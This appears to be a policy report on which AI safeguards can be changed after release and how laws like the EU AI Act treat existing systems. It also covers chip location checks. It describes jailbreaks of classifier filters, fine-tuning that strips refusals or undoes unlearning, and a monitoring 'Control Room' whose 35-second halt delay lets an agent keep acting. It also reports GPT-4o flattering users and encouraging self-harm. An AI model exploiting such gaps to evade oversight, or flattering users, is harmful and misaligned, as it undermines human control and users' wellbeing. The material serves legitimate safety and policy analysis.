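Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, but there are only 19 cases here, several with the same owners and regulators, so most combinations never occur. Checkpoints at Oakland, for example, made filters easy to inspect and also made it possible to shut out trucks without them, so it is impossible to separate the two effects in that case. Someone who already knows how a case ended may also judge its conditions to match the outcome, especially loosely defined ones such as whether a fix was proven.

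The cases are not a random sample. They are famous and well documented, and in nearly all of them a government had already adopted a rule. Proposals that incumbents stopped before they became law are mostly missing. For example, the NTSB first recommended a form of automatic train control in 1970, but a count of enacted rules would have left out that retrofit until 2008. Including more of these early defeats would probably make organised opposition look more important.

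Disasters make cause and effect harder to separate. The Chatsworth crash led to the PTC law, and a 2015 derailment in Philadelphia that killed eight people led a senior senator to withdraw his support for a five-year extension. A disaster can also make owners more careful without any new rule, or lead to other rules at the same time. Soon after Chatsworth, the FRA restricted train drivers' use of mobile phones, which could have prevented some of the same accidents as PTC. Because governments often act after an unusually bad year, deaths would probably fall somewhat in the following years even if the retrofit did nothing.

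The finding about consequences is least vulnerable to these problems, because the brick buildings and the German cars each allow comparisons within a single programme. The claims about who defends a rule are based on three industries, and evidence from a fourth could change them.

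## What can be changed in an AI system after it has been released?

The provider of a hosted model can change its behaviour within hours, but developers have to build in the longest-lasting safeguards while training a new model. Access rules, filters and instructions don't change a model's weights, while further training, removing specific knowledge and retraining change or replace them and usually cost more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, divides safety measures similarly. The times below are rough estimates for a large company with staff ready to do the work.

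| Layer | What it can fix | Time needed | Effect on downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rules and account checks | Who may use the model, and for what | Hours to weeks | None |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Requests and answers on known dangerous topics | Days to months | Holders can switch them off |
| Instructions to the model | Tone, format, topics to avoid | Hours | Holders write their own |
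| Further training | Habits, such as flattery or refusing too little | Days to weeks | Only if holders install the new version |
| Removing specific knowledge | A subject the model should not know | Days to weeks | Only if holders install the new version |
| Retraining from the start | Anything the model learned | Months | Only if holders install the new version |

### Measures around the model

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted, and at first only a small group of vetted cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies could use it. Anthropic can therefore give a customer more or less access without further training. These access rules last as long as the provider enforces them, but a criminal may still steal or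 borrow a vetted customer's account.

The filters on Fable 5 are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and stop the main model from answering. Anthropic spent a few months improving them before the release. It offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief early test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time.

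These are the company's own results from launch, and they can't show how well the filters will hold up after a year of attacks. In January 2026, before Fable 5 existed, Rathi and Radford (2026) wrote in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that people had found ways to get around earlier filters of this type with little effort. Shavell's case for exemptions covers only durable precautions. A filter needs constant upkeep, so his argument gives little support to exempting old models from a new filtering rule.

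The quickest thing to change is the instructions, which are text that the provider places ahead of the user's message. After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, began to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI first edited the instructions, which reduced the problem overnight, and then took about a day to restore the previous version of the model. Instructions work only as well as the model follows them, and users can often find wording that overrides them.

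### Changing what the model has learned

Developers can train a finished model further on examples of the behaviour they want, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack. Users cannot remove this training by rewording their instructions, but the training leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. Anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. Companies can also weaken the refusals by accident when they train a model on their own documents. This is less of a problem with a hosted model, because the provider decides who may train it.

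Unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a finished model, would be the nearest equivalent to fitting a filter to an old truck. It is meant to eliminate one hazard and leave the rest of the model alone, but so far its effects have not lasted. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the inventors of unlearning methods often claim resistance to thousands of examples of hostile training. When other researchers test the methods, even the best fail after several hundred steps, or rounds of adjustments to the weights. Methods that resist this training for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that training after the fact can never fully remove some kinds of knowledge.

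### Training without the dangerous material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the alternative of keeping the knowledge out from the beginning. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). Some models learned from ordinary data, and others from data without material relevant to biological weapons.

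The filtering had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms from a list based on sensitive biology papers. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small AI model then read the others and decided which to remove. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the search had caught, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

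For comparison, the researchers gave unfiltered models a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous text. They then tested all the models on fairly harmless biology questions related to weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder format, which did not show the choices together, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models had about as much general knowledge as the unfiltered model.

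Filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well until the researchers tampered with the models. When they trained the models further on the biology that filtering had removed, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after the original training. Further training on harmless encyclopedia text was enough to make circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not affect the filtered models.

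The filtered models still answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model with a search engine might look up what it had never learned. Circuit breaking helped against this, which is a reason to use it with filtering. No combination of defenses withstood further training and supplied passages together.

The experiment also used small models that had not been trained as chatbots, and it tested them with multiple-choice questions, which are a poor substitute for a real attempt to make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up from almost any large body of text.

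O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 300 million tokens is not much, about 0.05% of the text the models had originally learned from. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for such an attack would now cost less than $100. The attacker would still need suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be the harder part. The research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

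The main difficulty for a lawmaker considering a retrofit requirement is that developers cannot filter the training data of a finished model and have to train a replacement. If training costs $100 million, filtering the data beforehand adds less than $1 million, while filtering it afterwards costs about $101 million because the model must be trained again. That is more than 100 times as much, whereas a retrofitted truck filter costs two to six times as much as a factory one. Even a developer who filters in advance may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed too much, and may then have to start again.

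### Later tests of filtering

Several studies in 2026 tested whether the result holds elsewhere. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and compared removing individual tokens from the training data with removing whole documents. With tokens removed, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model did, which answers the worry that a model must understand a subject to know when to refuse.

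Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second measure to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, undoing both measures took 20 times as much further training as undoing filtering alone. Applying unlearning to a finished, filtered model raised the further training needed only 1.5 times. Even the larger amount was small, at about 2 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of the original training text.

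Maiwald and colleagues, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute, got a less encouraging result with models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and almost no worse at anything else. The effect grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters. But training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, even in the largest model, for about $80 of computing. Most of the original loss also came from a single family of viruses, so the filter protected much less against others.

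Filtering has sometimes failed outright. In a test cited by Casper and colleagues, it was ineffective on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, perhaps because of how the testers carried it out. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, a model trained only on web pictures that a filter had passed as safe still produced unsafe images 23% of the time. Further training on safe pictures made the generators' output less safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours, which fits most of these results.

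Together, the studies are good evidence that safeguards built in during training outlast those added later. They don't show that filtering would stop a capable attacker who already has the right data. All the models studied were far smaller than the most advanced ones, so it's unclear whether the trend towards stronger effects in larger models would continue.

### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o for everyone because it was a hosted model. Anthropic likewise suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch, then restored it. Neither company could do this with an open-weight model, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as having "no undo button". People were downloading the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues, and the company has no reliable way to stop them from using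 or sharing their copies.

Many downloaded copies of a model would probably not be replaced by a corrected version. German car makers' free software updates reached only about 60% of some older diesels, even though every car had a registered owner, and nobody keeps a register of people who have downloaded a model.

However, many holders of open-weight models are ordinary companies that a government can regulate. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States, where they help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. A regulator could order Airbnb to add filters or change models, much as California ordered truck owners to fit exhaust filters. With open weights, the work of a retrofit therefore falls to many users instead of one developer. But people who want a model without safeguards would ignore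 a retrofit requirement.

Regulators would first have to find the copies. In November 2026 a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China warned that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models in ways that are hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. Anysphere based the flagship model of its coding tool, Cursor, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer recognised it, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Spending figures are of little help, since Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash had paid nothing to the developers of the Chinese models they used.

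*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a report warning that if these Chinese models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The report bases this on the case of Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of telephone equipment. A congressional committee warned about them in 2012, but telephone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying from them, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" the equipment.

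DoorDash's evidence to the committees only partly supports the comparison. The company had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that it would need six months to replace one that was embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Replacing a model doesn't require physical work on masts. The estimate of several years is more plausible for the whole economy, where many firms may not know which model is inside the software they buy. The chairmen of the two committees, who want Chinese models kept out of federal contract work, also have a reason to emphasise the difficulty. One of their proposals, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, would reduce that difficulty.

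### Products built on one version

Replacing a hosted model also creates work for the companies that build on it, as DoorDash's six months show. A company writes instructions by trial and error until one version of the model gives good results, writes software that expects answers in a certain format, and tests the whole product. Some companies also train the model further on their own data, and would have to repeat that training with a new version.

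A change that hardly matters to a person can break a product built on an AI model. In 2023 the researchers Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 released three months apart. On a set of programming problems, 52% of the older version's answers ran without editing, compared with 10% of the newer version's, largely because the newer version added formatting around the code. A programmer could easily delete the formatting, but an automated system that passed the answer straight to another program would have failed.

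The problem is greater for agents, which use a model to carry out tasks in many steps. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, the agent completes about 82% of its tasks (0.99^20). If a safety update lowers the success rate per step to 97%, the agent completes only about 54%. The provider may see a drop of just two percentage points in its tests, even though the customer's agent now fails almost half the time.

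Providers often let customers keep using an older version of a model for a while, which gives them time to test the new one. This is a small private form of grandfathering, with the usual drawback that the old version keeps running without the improvement. Customers may also resist a change for reasons unrelated to reliability, as users did when a company withdrew a model they were attached to. A provider can avoid much of this trouble by adding a filter instead of changing the model, because most requests then get the same answers as before.

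### Capacity built in beforehand

Anthropic designed Fable 5 so that requests caught by a filter can still be answered. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. The same happens when someone appears to be collecting answers to train a competing model. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

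Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they catch some harmless requests. At launch it sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the older model, so drug researchers lost much of the benefit of the new one, at least until Anthropic admitted them to a programme for trusted users. But if somebody discovers another dangerous ability, Anthropic can extend the classifiers to cover it without withdrawing the model from everybody. This resembles leaving space in a factory for equipment that a later rule might require. The arrangement works only because every request passes through Anthropic's computers and the older model is still running.

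OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards for each stage from training to public release. A related document, *Control Room*, explains a central system that OpenAI built to track research jobs and halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), other AI systems monitor what a model is doing and can report a job to Control Room, which marks it as stopped. The next time the job asks for output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses.

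The delay arises because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them each time, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. At 100 tokens a second, a model could still write 3,500 tokens in 35 seconds, enough for an agent to take several actions. The system covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on its most advanced models, while OpenAI's public services have separate ways to shut a model down. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the jobs stop. OpenAI was able to make that the default because each job already needs permission to run, whereas a copy of gpt-oss on somebody else's computer can run without permission.

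## How do current AI laws treat systems already in use?

Under the European Union's AI Act, a hiring tool already on the market can be permanently exempt, while an image generator of the same age had four months to comply. The difference comes from Article 111, which covers systems released before the Act's rules applied. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, rewrote part of that article. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, a delay industry had lobbied for. High-risk systems are those in sensitive uses, such as safety components in medical devices or programs that rank job applicants.

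In the table, "first sold" also covers a product given away free and a company's first use of its own system.

| System or model | First sold before | What the Act requires of it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, in a listed use such as hiring or credit scoring | December 2, 2027 | Nothing under the high-risk rules, unless its design later changes significantly |
| High-risk, in a regulated product such as a medical device | August 2, 2028 | The same |
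| High-risk, intended for public authorities | The same two dates | Compliance by August 2, 2030 |
| Part of the EU's large border, visa and police databases | August 2, 2027 | Compliance by December 31, 2030 |
| General-purpose AI model | August 2, 2025 | Compliance by August 2, 2027 |
| Generator of synthetic text, images, audio or video | August 2, 2026 | Marked output by December 2, 2026 |
| Any system used for a prohibited practice | No exemption | Compliance as soon as the ban applies |

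### The same hiring tool, two days apart

Suppose a company makes a program that ranks job applications. If it first sells the program in the EU on December 3, 2027, it must already have checked its training data for bias, written technical documentation, made sure that a person can oversee the rankings, and completed a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the high-risk requirements. If it first sells the program on December 1, it has none of these duties, then or later, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption covers "operators", which include employers who use the program, so they are exempt from the high-risk duties too.

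The exemption also covers copies sold after the deadline. According to the Omnibus's recitals (its explanatory notes), a company that lawfully sells one copy before the deadline can go on selling the same "type and model" without certification. If it has 100 customers in December 2027 and gains 20% a year, it will have about 250 five years later, all using an exempt program. The Clean Air Act, by contrast, exempted only boilers that already existed, so the number of exempt boilers could only fall.

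Other laws still apply to the exempt program. The amended Act, consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves EU data protection law in force. It also lets member states give workers stronger protection against their employers' use of AI, so a national parliament could regulate old hiring tools.

If the company intends the program for public authorities as well, it must comply by August 2030. It might then upgrade the program for all its customers, because maintaining two versions costs money. A company that sells only to private employers has no such deadline.

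### What counts as a significant change

Only changes made after the high-risk rules start to apply can end the exemption, so the company could rewrite its whole program in November 2027 and still qualify. After that, the test is whether a change is significant. *Recital 177* of the original Act, on the European Commission's website, treats this as equivalent to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines by two conditions:

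- the provider did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment;
- the change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider had assessed it.

This definition does not suit exempt systems. The maker of an exempt hiring tool never carried out a conformity assessment, so it could not have planned any change in one, and every change meets the first condition if the definition is read literally. The second condition is hard to apply because it asks whether a change affects the tool's compliance with requirements it never had to meet.

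*Recital 128* gives a new operating system, software architecture or purpose as examples of changes that may count as substantial modifications. Changes that a system makes as it keeps learning after release are exempt only if the provider planned and assessed them in advance. The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification but was still working on them in June, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels research centre.

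The guidelines will need to cover products built on another developer's model. If the hiring tool relies on a hosted model and the provider withdraws that version, the company has to switch to another. Counting the switch as a significant change would end the exemption because of the provider's decision, but not counting it would let the company replace the part that ranks applicants and remain exempt. A sensible test might be whether the new model ranks applicants differently, which the company could check by running old applications through both versions.

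### Selling early and avoiding improvements

The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so claims about how companies will respond to the exemption are predictions. Critics mainly expect companies to rush to sell systems before the deadline. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil-society groups, warns of a "counter-productive incentive" to do so. The incentive should be strongest for the systems with the most obligations, which are also the riskiest.

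For example, a company would gain by launching early if complying would cost it €300,000 and launching an unfinished product a few months early would lose it €100,000 in sales. The postponement gave companies 16 more months to do this with systems for listed uses such as hiring. The legislators also chose fixed dates, whereas the Commission had proposed starting the rules some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available. Fixed dates help companies plan, whether they intend to comply or to avoid complying by launching early.

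The exemption may also discourage improvements. Suppose a fairer ranking method would earn the company €200,000 but would count as a significant change and trigger €300,000 in compliance costs. The company would leave the program as it was. If it later found a second improvement worth €200,000, it would make both, because it would pay for the initial compliance work only once. The modification trigger in the Clean Air Act apparently had a similar effect on exempt power plants.

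These incentives partly conflict. A company that rushes out an unfinished product will probably need to change it soon, and may lose the exemption by doing so. Competition also limits the second incentive, since customers can leave a vendor whose product falls behind. If vendors significantly redesigned half of the remaining exempt products each year, only about 6% would still be exempt after four years (0.5⁴), compared with about 66% if they redesigned a tenth each year (0.9⁴). AI products currently change quickly, which suggests the share would be closer to 6%, but the exemption gives vendors a reason to slow down.

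### A loophole or legal certainty?

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" and "a weak spot" in an interview for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), which Tech Policy Press published on April 2, three months before the Omnibus became law. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, told Soares that a hiring system sold before the deadline might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, said that a large part of the high-risk systems sold by then would never have to comply.

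The adopted text supports Caroli's reading. Vranken's forecast depends on how often companies redesign their products, and there is little evidence to test it. The Commission did no impact assessment, saying its amendments were technical.

The exemption predates the delay, and the EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, objected to it in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. In their January 2026 opinion on the Omnibus, they pointed out that a later deadline would let more "legacy" systems benefit from the exemption. They accepted that some of the reasons for delay were at least partly objective, but suggested keeping the original date for certain duties, such as transparency.

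The official reasons for the exemption are legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for people who already use the systems. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the original proposal for the delay, gave more specific reasons for it. Technical standards were missing, and member states had been slow to appoint the authorities and assessment bodies that would apply the rules. The Commission also missed a February deadline for its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and published a draft on May 19, 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). The European standards bodies were still working on the standards in September, according to Verfassungsblog (2026), a website on constitutional law.

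The missing standards are a good reason for delay, as the unfinished braking system was for American railroads. But makers of old systems can also use the standards once they are ready, so the current lack of standards does not justify a permanent exemption.

Companies can have legal certainty without an exemption for systems already in use, because they can plan around a 2030 deadline just as easily. The EU AI Act already sets that deadline for systems used by public authorities. EDRi argues that timely guidance and properly funded regulators would have given companies more certainty than postponement. That is reasonable, but the guidance was already late when EDRi made the argument.

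Continuity is a stronger argument for exempting some systems than others. A hospital might have to stop using a diagnostic program if its maker had gone out of business and nobody else could bring it into compliance. An employer that lost its hiring tool could read the applications or buy another product. Some of the duties for high-risk systems, such as human oversight, also take continuing effort, and Shavell's case for exempting old equipment does not extend to precautions of that kind.

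### Older general-purpose models

The EU AI Act does not exempt general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025, but it gives their providers until August 2, 2027 to comply. Providers must document how their models work, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

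Even if a developer writes new documentation for an old model, it cannot change how the training data was collected. The European Commission addressed this problem in its July 2025 guidelines, which do not require providers to retrain older models, or make them unlearn material, where the providers cannot correct what they did in the past, where information about the training data is no longer available, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify each such gap in their copyright policy and their summary of the training content.

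This concession is narrower than the one for high-risk systems, because the provider must still do whatever it can and disclose what it cannot do. However, the provider makes the first judgement about what is disproportionate, and outsiders may find that judgement hard to check without the missing records. The concession also does little to reduce hazards a model learned in its original training, since the guidelines do not require a provider to retrain the model where that is impractical.

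### Four months to mark synthetic content

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that other software can detect. A provider might attach a label to an image file or alter its pixels in a pattern too faint to see. Providers had to do this immediately for systems first sold on or after August 2, 2026, and by December 2 for older ones.

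The Commission had proposed a six-month transition, and the legislators shortened it to four months. Truck owners and hospitals had years to comply with their retrofit requirements, but the provider of a hosted image generator can add the mark for every user at once. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the postponement applied only to marking, not to the Act's other transparency duties, such as those covering chatbots and deepfakes.

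Providers also had help from the Commission's guidelines on the transparency duties and a voluntary code of practice on marking, both mentioned in the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The deadline passed on December 2, 2026, too recently for reliable figures on compliance. When figures appear, they should separate hosted generators from open-weight ones, because copies of open-weight generators downloaded earlier will keep producing unmarked images.

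### The ban on "nudification" apps

Nudification apps make realistic nude or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Omnibus added these apps, along with systems that produce child sexual abuse material, to the Act's list of prohibited practices. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, about four months after the Omnibus came into force. Article 111 does not exempt older systems from it.

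For providers, the ban covers systems intended to make such material. It also covers general image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes and that lack reasonable safeguards. Providers can keep these generators on the market by adding such safeguards. The recitals list options such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and images, and detecting abuse.

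Soares reported that Marie Seck and Magdalena Maier, researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, had criticised earlier drafts for requiring "effective" safeguards without explaining what that meant. Under the final recitals, which are somewhat clearer, safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, including when users try foreseeable ways around them. Regulators still have to decide what counts as sufficiently unlikely.

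Open-weight generators are harder to deal with because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The law appears to allow for this. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, and the recitals mention open-source releases as an example. A business that uses a downloaded copy to make the banned material is itself breaking the law.

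An exemption for existing systems would have been hard to defend here. Exempting an old hiring tool spares its maker the cost of redesigning a product that has legitimate uses. An app built to make people in photographs appear nude has no legitimate use, and makers of general image generators can comply with the rule without taking their products off the market.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have regulated the developers of the most advanced AI models without a comparable exemption for older models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must cover all their frontier models,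 regardless of when they released them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

One of the law's duties does depend on a release. When a developer deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and limits. Suppose a large developer released one frontier model in December 2025 and another in February 2026. Its framework must cover both, and it must report a critical incident involving either, but it must publish a release report only for the second, unless it substantially modifies the first. This modification trigger deters improvement much less than the EU's, because the developer has to write a report instead of bringing a whole system into compliance.

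New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. These duties fall on the developer and continue after a model's release, so a company cannot avoid them by releasing a model early.

The states could omit an exemption partly because their laws require less. A developer can describe how it manages an old model's risks and report incidents involving it without changing the model, whereas the EU's high-risk rules can require a new design. The computing threshold also excludes many older models, probably including most released before 2025. Because California lets each company write its own framework, the safeguards on an older model depend largely on what its developer has promised.

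## How have AI companies and users responded to requirements on deployed systems?

AI companies have lobbied mostly over whether and when new rules should take effect, and which government should write them. This lobbying is weak evidence of how they would react to a rule that changes a product people already use. Few such rules have taken effect, and the EU's requirement to mark synthetic content did not apply to older generators until December 2, 2026. The closest evidence comes from a dispute over AI chips and from users' protests when OpenAI withdrew a model.

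### The European letter of July 2025

On July 3, 2025, the heads of 46 European companies and associations asked the European Commission to suspend the AI Act's main duties for two years. They included executives of Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral. Until then, large American technology companies had done most of the lobbying against the Act, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. Many of the new opponents mainly buy AI.

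The executives argued that complex rules threatened both European AI developers and other industries' ability to use AI on the scale that global competition required, as The Sun Malaysia reported. They also wanted the pause to last until technical standards and guidance were ready, which they described as putting "regulatory quality over speed", according to the technology site Silicon Canals. The lack of standards was temporary, but the argument about competition would apply just as well two years later, so it supports weaker rules more than it supports a pause. The executives did also ask for simpler rules.

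The letter's signatories wanted to postpone duties that had not yet started, for both old and new systems. The letter is therefore evidence of resistance to the Act as a whole, but not much evidence about resistance to changing existing products.

The EU later postponed the rules for high-risk systems, by 16 months for uses such as hiring, but the letter was probably not the main cause. Poland had already raised a possible pause at a ministers' meeting on June 5, and the Czech government had called for a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Commission said that month it was open to a pause if the compliance tools were not ready in time. Soon after the letter, the Commission said it would keep to its timetable, but it proposed the delay that November, when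 the standards were still missing.

The executives did not get what they asked for on general-purpose models. The duties for those models began on schedule in August 2025, after the Commission had published a code of practice to help developers comply. The Commission thus accepted a delay only where such tools were missing. Lobbying may still have affected the length of the delay, but we can't tell how much from public statements, because the Commission and the executives gave the same reason for it.

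### Location checks for AI chips

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes large-scale smuggling that undermines the restrictions. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check whether exported chips have reached a forbidden destination. The check could be an inspection, a statement from the company or a signal from the chip.

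A signal can work because data takes time to travel. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip is at most

100 × t kilometres

from the server. For example, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. The method fails if somebody copies the chip's key to a computer near the server.

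The Chip Security Act would probably exempt most chips already abroad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) required a check on each chip "before it is exported, reexported, or in-country transferred", and extended the deadline for introducing this requirement from 180 days after enactment to one year. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 omits "before", but still covers only a product that "is exported" or transferred. The House Rules Committee (2026) published similar wording in June. On an ordinary reading, a chip installed in a Malaysian data centre before the rule starts would need no check unless its owner later transferred it. California similarly required pollution devices on old cars only when they changed hands.

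This exemption will matter less if owners replace their chips quickly. Congress might also be able to cover existing chips at modest cost, because the bill would allow software and on-site audits as well as new hardware.

### Nvidia's objection

In August 2025, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in way to disable its chips would be "a gift to hackers", since the same products run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper chip, the US government's failed encryption device, as proof that a built-in control creates a single point of failure.

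This is a strong argument against a remote off switch, particularly one in hardware that nobody can repair after sale. It is weaker against location checks, which do not require a way to turn a chip off. A thief with a chip's location key could fake its position, which would defeat the export rule but would not expose the customer's data. Stolen copies of Clipper's spare keys would have let the thief listen to private calls. Nvidia accepts optional tracking software under the user's control, but a smuggler would switch it off.

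Nvidia also had a commercial reason to deny that its chips could be tracked. Fortune (2025) reported that China's internet regulator had summoned the company on July 31, 2025, over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia published its reply in both Chinese and English. The objection may have been sincere and also partly intended for Chinese customers.

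Supporters of the bill reply that location checks would help American exporters. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety measures, argues that without the checks, officials must choose between broad restrictions, which lead buyers to Chinese chips, and looser ones, which let smugglers divert more American chips. It also says signal-based checks can protect privacy and avoid government surveillance. NBC News reported that some companies signed a letter supporting the bill and disputed the claim that it would damage foreign sales.

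The industry also questioned whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Independent engineers could settle the question by testing the method on chips in known places.

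Some critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill allows "periodic" inspections and does not require surprise visits. An owner who knew the date could hide smuggled chips. Rehman also suspects that industry pressure led to the longer deadlines.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026. In July, senators planned to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, despite significant opposition to all three from the technology industry (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On December 3, while Congress was still negotiating, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip measures that lawmakers wanted in the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures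 for Defense Bill*, 2026).

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to VentureBeat, they argued that the old model responded to their feelings in a steady, familiar tone and that nothing else gave them the same help with daily tasks and personal problems. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

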